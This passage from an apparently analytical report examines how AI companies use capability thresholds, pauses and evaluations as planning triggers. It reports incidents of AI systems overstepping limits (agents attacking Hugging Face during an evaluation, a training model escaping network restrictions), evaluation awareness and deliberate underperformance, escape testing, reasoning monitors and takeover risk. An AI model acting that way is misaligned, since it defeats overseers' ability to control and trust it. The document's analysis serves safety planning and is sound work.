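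It could also test advance planning better than these ten runs did. None of the Robot Insurgency players had an agreed trigger or a prepared plan, so their difficulties do not show that one would have helped. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players a way to identify the attacker, or written plans to criticise. RAND could go further by giving every group the same background information and a random selection of groups a plan with triggers as well. It could then compare how quickly the groups acted and how often their response suited the real attacker.

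This would take many runs, but RAND appears to have the capacity. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues ran a single scenario about AI-designed viruses ten times with 119 participants (*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, 2026). RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total number of exercises in the hundreds. The researchers would have to include false alarms as well as real attacks. Otherwise, a plan that made players act faster would look better even if it also made them act when they should have waited.

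## Capability thresholds at AI companies

RAND's players had no agreed trigger, but some AI companies have had triggers since 2023, when they began publishing capability levels at which they would strengthen their safeguards. Their models have already reached some of these levels, so the companies' record is the closest thing to a field test of triggers in AI. That record is still short, and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

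### Tripwires and buffers

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea behind these thresholds in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He calls the capability named in an if-then commitment a *tripwire*. His main example is the ability to guide a non-expert through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model would have to stop users from getting that help and store the model securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer could not do both, it should not release or even keep the model.

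Karnofsky expected the idea to appeal both to people who think such models will arrive soon, since they can expect safeguards soon, and to people who doubt the models will ever arrive, since they can expect it to require little more than testing.

To allow for lead time, he also suggested that developers leave a "buffer" and act when tests indicate that a tripwire is near. But most tests are much easier than the dangerous task, so a model that fails them is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore proposed adding "limit evals", the hardest tests that developers could practically run. One would require the model to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeded, the developer would have no practical way left to show that the model was safe,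 and should act as if it were dangerous.

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to hold for long against commercial pressure. He hoped that governments could base regulation on them, conceivably within about two years. He suggested that, until then, companies could include an "escape clause" letting them abandon a commitment if a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model.

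### What the companies have promised

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) with Google DeepMind's framework as Karnofsky described it in 2024. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signpost | Tests and other evidence, with a public report every three to six months | Tests of biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement abilities | Early-warning tests |
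| Trigger | Thresholds for known weapons, novel weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research | Two levels in each area, High and Critical | "Critical capability levels" |
| Prepared action | Safeguards, monitoring, security research and risk reports | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Security and deployment measures, chosen case by case |
| When the action is due | By target dates in a public roadmap, for some goals | Before release at High, and also during development at Critical | Before a model reaches the level, or the company pauses or adds more tests |

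These deadlines set when safeguards must be ready, but not when the company must start work on them. Unlike a water authority facing sea-level rise, an AI company can give itself more time by stopping training, so a promise to pause protects it if it misjudges how long the safeguards will take to prepare. A company that gives up the promise has to set its triggers earlier to get the same protection. Even with the promise, a pause would not stop competitors' models from improving.

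At most of these thresholds, the company adds safeguards and continues its strategy of building more capable models. In Walker's terms, adding safeguards is a defensive or corrective action. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases its commitments do not cover, but none of the thresholds in the table requires a company to reassess its strategy.

### Claude Opus 4: a threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

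Anthropic's original 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It included filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, without having shown that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) later explained that its models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a laboratory trial with human participants, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

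Here, a written threshold changed the plan without an incident having to happen first. This probably worked because Anthropic had prepared the safeguards in advance and a false alarm would not be very expensive, since the company could apply them "at reasonable costs" to its operations. Under those conditions, it made sense to act as soon as the company could not rule out the danger. The same rule is harder to follow when it requires a company to stop selling a product.

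### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic removed this general pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, so it could not use them to persuade other companies or governments to act. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. And no company could achieve the highest levels of protection alone; Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

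Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of AI development. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also makes commitments that apply when it is confident that competitors are following the same recommendations.

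This revision, the largest change of strategy in the record, came from a failed assumption rather than a capability threshold or an incident. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help. In RAND's terms, this assumption was load-bearing and vulnerable. As far as the published policy shows, Anthropic had a trigger for its models' abilities but none for the failure of this assumption, which it acknowledged only after two and a half years.

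Critics saw the change as a broken promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists criticisms by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself more tightly than it was.

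### OpenAI goes from High to Critical in seven months

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI for the first time treated a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI described the decision as a precaution in the model's system card. Six months later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a Critical model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical. Two days later it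 began a limited release, reserving the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

A written threshold changed how OpenAI developed and released Astra but did not stop its release. Security concerns raised by a July attack, described below, may also have influenced the decision, though OpenAI says Astra was not involved in it.

OpenAI had little warning. It had begun introducing the stricter controls while developing Astra, but the pause shows that some of the work did not yet meet them. If controls for a Critical model take a year to build, OpenAI would have had to start about five months before it first treated a model as High, so waiting to reach one level before preparing for the next would be too late.

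OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, partly anticipated this. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, OpenAI promised to strengthen security when it reached the High threshold or forecast that it would, and to stop developing any model that remained Critical after safeguards. The 2025 version lets it continue developing a Critical model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The difference may be small in practice, because the 2023 rating also took safeguards into account. Under both versions, OpenAI judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

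### Pauses after incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI acted after the breach and after finding that Astra might be Critical. It described the new measures as part of a wider tightening of standards, so neither cause fully explains the pause.

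OpenAI did not set a fixed end date for all the paused work. Its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said teams could not proceed until they met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This is a better rule than a fixed number of weeks, provided OpenAI does not relax the requirements as the delay gets longer.

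The September pause had a clearer cause and did not depend on a capability threshold. On 20 September, a model in training got past its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. So a test of the model's behaviour prompted the delay, rather than a test of its abilities or an accident outside the company.

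The incidents undermined the assumption that OpenAI could keep its models inside isolated test environments. A model can reveal this weakness without reaching a new level of ability on any test, so a company that watches only capability thresholds may miss it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that such environments are not enough on their own. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Escape attempts, and the share that succeed, would be reasonable signposts for this assumption.

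OpenAI has also shortened the lead time for stopping a research model's output. Its new "Control Room" can do this within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家, but a person or monitoring system must first notice the problem.

### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

Anthropic's policy defines its threshold for automated research in more detail than any other threshold. The threshold is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met by a "dramatic acceleration", in which AI progress reaches twice the pace Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help. For this second route, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and continuing the trend must be likely to bring further acceleration.

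Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if researchers would normally achieve a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement, because two ninefold gains multiply. The policy separates this from doubling researchers' productivity. METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests that productivity can rise much more than the pace of progress. Staff using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express, but METR estimated that the pace of progress had risen by a factor of only 1.9. The staff estimates came from informal polls and interviews, so they may also be too high.

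The evidence about this threshold changed several times within three months:

- In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.
- On 2 November, it told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.
- On 5 November, METR published its findings, including the estimate of 1.9.
- On 9 November, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.
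- On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written partly by a bot, reconstructs this sequence from Anthropic's stock market filings. It points out that the last two statements can both be true, because the system card was about one model and the filing about the company's research as a whole.

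Here Anthropic is using a forecast trigger, since its definition allows it to act on a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes. Including expectations is sound because benchmark scores can show an acceleration only after the research has taken place. Anthropic admitted in the 2 November filing that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until it had happened.

Even so, the trigger may have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. That was almost four months before Anthropic's announcement, long enough for METR's time horizon to double on recent trends.

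The prepared response was also incomplete. Anthropic had promised ambitious security research, detailed monitoring of its own AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and reports with outside review. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October it completed an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months ahead of its target date. But when it announced that it had met the threshold, it said it was still "evaluating the implications". According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, it was also considering changes to its policy to preserve human control over AI development. A planner would want to work out the implications and decide on any policy changes before the threshold was met.

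### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had also postponed the general release of some advanced models while it improved its defences against misuse. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei called the training delay a proactive step and said that no safety or security risk had caused it.

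Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, which gave it more time to prepare. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. It would also wait 14 days after training each more capable model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. That leaves time for one METR evaluation but little time to act on the result. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

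By Anthropic's account, no incident caused the delay. A threshold may have influenced it, but the announcement that Anthropic had met one cannot have caused it, because the delay came first. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in training a new model in its prospectus of 26 October, two weeks before the announcement. Anthropic may have expected to reach the threshold and acted early, which would be good planning. This would be easier to confirm if the company had written down beforehand what would cause a delay.

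Tech Trenches raises the related objection that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check when training begins. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real. Outsiders still cannot tell how much of the time Anthropic needed for safety work and how much it would have lost anyway. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei has called six weeks "very substantial". Six weeks is a long time in a competitive market, but it may not be long enough to build the safeguards.

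### Readings that fall on both sides of a threshold

Dewar and colleagues wanted signposts to be unambiguous and hard to misrepresent. Anthropic defines its research threshold with an exact number, a factor of 2, but it is unclear from the evidence whether the company has crossed it. METR estimated the factor at 1.9, with a confidence interval that includes 2. According to Zinner, METR also calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version of Anthropic's August report. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 2 would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year, and a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold improvement. The smaller improvement would not meet the definition, although the danger would be practically the same.

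People who had seen much of the same evidence also disagreed. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading its report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to thezvi. She may have been judging a later date, but a clear signpost should leave less room for interpretation.

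METR's time horizon can be even harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours) but did not consider them robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that is about a year and a half of growth.

Assuming a four-month doubling time, the hypothetical company with a tipping point of 160 hours would start work at 20 hours. If the current estimate were 11.3 hours, it could still wait. If it were 71 hours, the company should already have started, and if it were 270 hours, its safeguards would be inadequate. The company would have to decide which estimate to believe before choosing a response.

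METR had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the company's trigger was above the range its signpost could reliably measure. The longer tasks METR added in November may extend that range, but the company would have needed them before its models reached those longer horizons.

### Tests that wear out

AI tests have needed replacing much sooner than tide gauges, which stay useful for decades. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. About 14 months later, in September 2026, QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6 per cent and that Epoch had declared the test saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch had corrected errors in the problems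 in the meantime.

Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, in which models have to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments operate. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored about half a per cent when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

A test must remain unsaturated for longer than a company needs to respond to its results. If a company had chosen ARC-AGI-3 in March and needed a year to prepare for a model that scored 60 per cent, it would have had to start about six months before the test existed. Planners therefore need to have a harder test ready before the current one is close to saturation, and to evaluate some models on both so that they can tell how a trigger on the old test translates to the new one.

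When a test saturates, the company still knows that its models have passed everything the test could measure. It can treat this as a reason to act or to find a better test, much as Karnofsky proposed for limit evals. But neither FrontierMath nor ARC-AGI-3 measures danger directly, so a high score should lead to closer testing rather than automatically to burdensome safeguards.

### Who can distort the reading

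Companies can influence the results of their own tests. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with software features that OpenAI had designed to help it manage information. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test, while the ARC Prize Foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models. Both scores are accurate, and the higher one may be more relevant to safety because attackers can also build helpful software around a model. A company that wants to use a score as a trigger has to set the testing conditions before it sees the results.

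A company that wants to avoid costly safeguards may prefer a low score, but one that is selling shares may benefit from showing rapid progress. The redactions in METR's report also make its findings harder to check. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, and one solution is to let several independent reviewers see the private evidence.

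AI models can also distort results if they recognise that they are being tested. A model with this *evaluation awareness* might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability by deliberately performing badly. In one OpenAI training run, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. The rise makes a reassuring result harder to trust, although it does not show that the model changed its answers to mislead anyone. Researchers who look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning will also miss any that the model does not write down.

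Averaging does not solve this problem the way it does random errors in water levels, because a model may behave differently in every test than it does in real use. Developers need other kinds of evidence, such as results from monitoring models during real work, as OpenAI now does in most of its deployments.

### Do thresholds yield when they become costly?

The best argument for thresholds is that companies prepared for them. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters against weapons-related requests. Karnofsky's primer quotes the company as saying that several teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for ASL-3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on the same ideas in their rules. Anthropic itself is the source for the claim that its policy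 influenced these developments, though the filters and rules do exist.

Thresholds also led to disclosure. Because Anthropic had published its definition of dramatic acceleration, METR could argue publicly that the company might have crossed that threshold. Anthropic's policy now requires at least one outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on models that have crossed it.

The opposing charge is that companies follow thresholds when the required response is manageable and change them when it is not. Anthropic's record gives this some support. The company applied ASL-3 when doing so was manageable. It later dropped its general promise to pause, before it had reached capability levels at which keeping that promise might have been very burdensome. It has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Frequent revision can be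 a sign of learning, but it also weakens each version as a commitment.

As with the invented town's flood standard, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company that weakens its policy has changed its mind or is retreating from a commitment. Anthropic has partly dealt with this by saying who may change the policy. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. The company also publishes the differences between versions. It has not specified in advance which reasons would justify a weaker promise.

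Anthropic can reply that it has made sacrifices for safety. Amodei has listed several, including strict filtering of biology questions and a delay in releasing Mythos, according to thezvi. Tech Trenches reports that he thought the Mythos delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. The company also delayed its next training run in November without waiting for its competitors to do the same. This weakens the claim that it puts its business ahead of safety whenever the two conflict. It also slightly weakens Anthropic's own argument from February, since it showed that one company can slow down alone, at least for six weeks.

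Whether Anthropic was right to drop the pledge depends mainly on what its competitors would do during a long pause. If they carried on with weaker safeguards, the pause could leave everyone less safe, as Anthropic argues. If some of them slowed down too, or if Anthropic's own models were the main danger, the pledge would have been valuable. No company has yet made a long pause, so this is untested. Every leading developer can make Anthropic's argument about the others, which is why Karnofsky thought voluntary commitments would eventually need regulation behind them.

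## Applying the methods to an AI safety plan

A few writers have proposed using these planning methods for AI. None reports results from a real plan, and *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal, says its author knew of nobody doing this kind of modelling for AI governance.

### Proposals to simulate AI governance

*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces AI governance researchers to simulation methods. The second part, *Rebooting AI Governance*, proposes an *agent-based model*, a simulation in which governments, companies and users each follow their own rules and affect one another. Researchers would use it to find futures in which a policy does badly, search for policies that do better there, and then test those policies in tens of thousands of other futures. Officials would choose among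 the resulting policies, each better on some measures and worse on others.

The author warns against building such a model on conventional economics, which often assumes perfect foresight and markets in equilibrium. Neither assumption suits a sudden advance in AI. But researchers would still have to write rules for how developers respond to regulation and how stronger systems cause harm, with little evidence to base them on. The author calls the article's sketches of a model "very rough and preliminary".

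The 2026 proposal would combine simulations like these with adaptive planning, mainly for think tanks. For example, if China besieged Taiwan, a think tank might have two days to take a prepared policy to officials it already knew. Its choice of policy might depend on which party was about to take office.

The author also describes a surprise that assumption-based planning might have prevented. People in the author's circles had spent years debating whether anyone could keep an advanced AI system confined. They had assumed, without saying so, that developers would want to confine their systems. Then they heard about the founding of OpenAI, which in their view did not intend to try.

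The author of the proposal accepts that signposts may be hard to see. If everyone keeps information secret for as long as possible, the first visible sign may come when it is already time to act. Think tanks that share one model could also make the same mistake. Even so, the author expects no major hurdles in applying "a tried and tested method to a new field". The experience with floods gives less reason for confidence, because none of the three plans described earlier has yet followed a trigger from signpost to finished response.

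### Could planners just use probabilities?

Some readers of *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, the first part of the series, doubted that deep uncertainty needs special methods. One argued that planners who know nothing about the likelihood of *n* outcomes can give each a probability of 1/*n*. In this reader's example, an action might be worth 1,000, 500 or −500 units, and doing nothing is worth zero. With equal probabilities, the action is worth 333 units on average, so the planners should take it.

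This result depends on how planners list the outcomes. If they divide the bad outcome into four kinds of accident, each worth −500, there are six outcomes and the average falls to −83. By that average, they should now do nothing, although they have learned nothing new about the world. Another commenter noted more generally that each added scenario changes the weight of all the others. This commenter preferred to look for actions that make sense under many probabilities, identify the information that would change the decision, and build an adaptive pathway from there.

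Planners can still calculate under deep uncertainty, and they should use any real evidence they have about likelihoods. However, planners who try to minimise their worst possible regret may give up large benefits to protect themselves against something very unlikely. An adaptive plan reduces that loss only when a warning comes early enough for them to postpone the precautions that require giving up those benefits.

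### Fixed triggers or room for judgement

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compared four sets of AI rules and guidelines from the United States, China and the European Union. All four could change, but none specified what information would trigger a change. For example, it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before it added an application to its list of high-risk systems. President Trump revoked one of the four, an American executive order, in January 2025.

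Kolt and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a defect, because nobody can write detailed rules for every contingency, and open-ended standards let regulators respond to things they did not foresee. But they also want regulators to act early, for instance by tightening safety standards after interim test results instead of waiting for a full study. They argue that when harm spreads between connected systems, the cost of delay multiplies, while the cost of precautions usually adds up. If a harm costs $1 million and doubles every month, while precautions cost $1 million a month, then after six months the harm has reached $64 million and the precautions have cost $6 million. The argument is much weaker for harms that do not spread.

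*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) calls for organisations to make more detailed commitments. AI companies have triggers for their own models, but outsiders do not know how each company, cloud provider or government agency would respond in a crisis. Some dangers also fall between the triggers, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself any further.

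Mengesha cites experiments in which players could prevent a climate catastrophe by together contributing enough money. When they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. This is a good reason to agree on thresholds in advance, but agreeing on a number does not remove uncertainty about where the danger begins, so a company could act as promised when its trigger is reached and still be too late.

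Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" as a remedy. A public authority would publish scenarios, and each organisation would file the threshold at which it would act, what it would do and what resources it would use. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts in these plans before a crisis. Organisations might also put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha concedes that some might file plans that they cannot carry out or do not intend to. Regular exercises could expose the unworkable plans, but probably not the insincere ones.

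The two papers are compatible if planners fix the trigger for a review and leave some of the response to judgement. Officials would then have to review the evidence when the signpost reached its trigger, but could still adapt their response if something unexpected happened.

### The AI 2040 roadmap

Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have drafted an alignment roadmap that is closer to a pathway map for an AI company. It supplements the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a forum discussion, lists Greenblatt and Larsen among its six named authors.

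The roadmap covers a less hopeful case, called Plan C, in which a responsible company leads its competitors by one to 12 months and is willing to use part of that lead on safety. Greenblatt and Larsen describe the roadmap as rough research notes. They think an AI takeover is arguably the most likely result even if the company follows the plan, because the company would have so little time.

The company first prepares until AI has roughly tripled the speed of its research labour. It then uses AI for safety work while guarding against sabotage by those systems. It pauses when its models are capable enough that they could take over AI development and safety research if it could trust them. The company uses most of its remaining lead to make them trustworthy, then hands the work over to them.

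Greenblatt and Larsen also describe circumstances that would change this sequence. A company with a large lead could pause earlier. A company could also pause earlier if its security were so poor that foreign rivals advanced mainly by stealing its work, because slowing down would slow them too. A company that could safely control stronger models, and get more useful research from them, might continue for longer before handing over. If alignment looked too hard, a company could let competitors overtake it and devote all its resources to safety.

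These are real decision points that depend on events instead of dates, but the signposts are ambiguous. Anthropic staff's estimates of their productivity would put the company well past the first phase, but METR's figure of 1.9 measures overall progress, so it does not show whether research labour has tripled. The trigger for the pause is even harder to observe, because the company must judge what a model could do if it were trustworthy. Greenblatt and Larsen themselves expect companies to do something much less reasonable than the roadmap recommends.

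### A trial on Google DeepMind's plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan to prevent AI from seriously harming humanity. The plan focuses on people misusing AI and on *misalignment*, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The company would train models to behave well, and would also limit and monitor them in case the training failed.

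The plan meets the first requirement of assumption-based planning because it contains hard choices. Shah and colleagues prefer safeguards that fit into current training methods over approaches that might give stronger guarantees but arrive too late. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence for later work. They also list four background assumptions and explain how each affects the plan, so an analyst can skip much of the usual search for assumptions.

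The first assumption is that nothing fundamental will limit AI to human ability. It is probably not load-bearing. Shah and colleagues point out that AI systems with only human abilities could still achieve things that people cannot, by running at much greater speed and scale. Human supervisors would struggle to keep up, so the company would still need AI to help with oversight.

The second and third assumptions are harder to use as written. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030 and that automated research will cause runaway acceleration. Even if neither has happened by 2031, both may still have been plausible. To find the unstated assumptions, planners can ask RAND's question of what would have to be true for the company's response to work. For timelines, the company must be able to finish its safeguards before powerful AI arrives. For acceleration, AI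 must be able to speed up safety research enough to keep pace with the rest of AI research.

The fourth assumption, continuity, could fail as stated. Shah and colleagues expect no large jumps in general AI ability as long as computing power, research effort and other inputs increase gradually.

The last row of the table comes from a different plan, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote for a world in which AI could replace top AI researchers by 2027. His plan relies heavily on monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

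The table is an illustration. Neither company nor author proposed these triggers, and the lead times are rough estimates made here.

| Assumption | Signpost | Trigger | Shaping action | Hedging action | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company can finish its safeguards before powerful AI arrives | METR's time horizon | 20 hours | Delay training and seek agreed waiting periods | Rehearse installing the safeguards | 12 months |
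| AI can speed up safety research enough to keep pace | The speed-up in safety research and in AI progress | Progress reaches 1.5 times its old pace and safety research lags for two quarters | Reserve computing power for safety research | Prepare limits on using AI to build stronger AI | 9 months |
| General ability rises without large jumps | The gap between each model's predicted and measured ability | A gap twice the largest earlier one | Increase computing power in smaller steps | Isolate each new model until tests are complete | Act now, because a jump may give no warning |
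| People can monitor a model's written reasoning | The share of planted misbehaviour that monitors miss | More than 33 misses in 1,000 tests | Keep the monitors' verdicts out of training | Build controls that do not need the reasoning | 9 months |

### Enough time to finish the safeguards

Shah and colleagues call their approach "anytime", meaning that Google DeepMind should be able to put the safeguards in place quickly if it has to. The company could measure how long this takes by choosing a model, ordering the full set of safeguards and timing the work. The Environment Agency underestimated its lead times on the Thames, and an AI company could easily do the same.

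The trigger of 20 hours comes from the earlier invented example, in which safeguards stop being enough at 160 hours. Two of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 were already above that trigger. The lowest was 11.3 hours, and with a four-month doubling time the best models would go from there to 20 hours by about October. Under all three estimates, then, the trigger is reached by the end of 2026 and work should start, although METR did not consider any of them robust.

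That advice still depends on the invented figure of 160 hours. METR's tasks also cover a narrower range of skills than the system Google DeepMind is concerned about, which would match the top 1 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical work. A long time horizon on software tasks would be a reason to test a model's other skills, but it would not prove that the model had reached that level.

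The assumption can also fail in the opposite direction, if progress slows. Google DeepMind will then have favoured quick safeguards when it had time to develop better ones. This is a serious possibility, because the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey did not expect general AI until 2050. The company could review its priorities if the time horizon less than doubled in a year, since the recent trend is an eightfold rise. It should still fund some slower research now, because it cannot recover several lost years once it sees that slowdown.

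Google DeepMind can shape this assumption by delaying its own training, but a six-week delay like Anthropic's would cover only about a ninth of a one-year lead time. Agreed waiting periods would help more because they would also bind competitors, but the company cannot impose them alone.

### Safety research that keeps pace

Google DeepMind may give AI systems more of its safety work if research accelerates. Shah and colleagues say that the company could adapt their plan to produce an AI safety researcher, although they did not design it mainly for that purpose. This option is useful only if AI is good enough at safety research.

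Suppose a company finds ten new safety problems a month and fixes ten. If AI progress becomes 1.9 times as fast and the number of new problems rises in proportion, the company will find 19 a month. If AI makes its safety team only 1.3 times as fast, the team will fix 13 a month, leaving 72 unsolved problems after a year. A company that measured only its safety team's productivity would see an improvement and might miss the growing backlog.

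Judging by METR's estimate, Anthropic has probably met the first half of the trigger. That estimate does not apply directly to Google DeepMind. Assessing the second half would require a comparable measure for safety research, such as the time a team takes to go from finding a problem to testing a solution. Planners would need about three months to design the measure and six months to establish a baseline, hence the nine-month estimate.

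Safety research may lag. In METR's November tests, models were weaker at judgement than at coding, and Greenblatt and Larsen expect difficult, hard-to-check conceptual research to hold back a handover to AI. If safety research does lag, Google DeepMind might need to limit its use of AI for building stronger models. Managers could apply such a limit within days if they had agreed on it beforehand, but otherwise might argue about it for months.

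### Progress without large jumps

Continuity is the most clearly load-bearing of the four background assumptions. Shah and colleagues use it to justify testing their safeguards as they go and preparing only for the next few increases in scale. They acknowledge that a single leap from a chatbot to a system that made all human work obsolete would very likely expose a major unforeseen problem.

According to Kolt and colleagues, developers can predict a model's average training error quite well from its size, data and computing power, but they cannot reliably predict particular abilities. For example, OpenAI's o3 solved over 25 per cent of the FrontierMath problems, when earlier models had solved only 2 per cent. AISI later found two models well above its trend in cyber ability.

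These jumps do not refute continuity, because Shah and colleagues are concerned with general ability. Shah and colleagues also allow for very fast progress in calendar time if computing power and research effort are growing quickly. Outsiders often cannot see those inputs, so they cannot tell whether a sudden rise in scores was a real discontinuity. Google DeepMind can check this for its own models by recording a prediction before each training run. It should predict cyber and biological abilities separately, because a dangerous jump in one ability may hardly change an average score.

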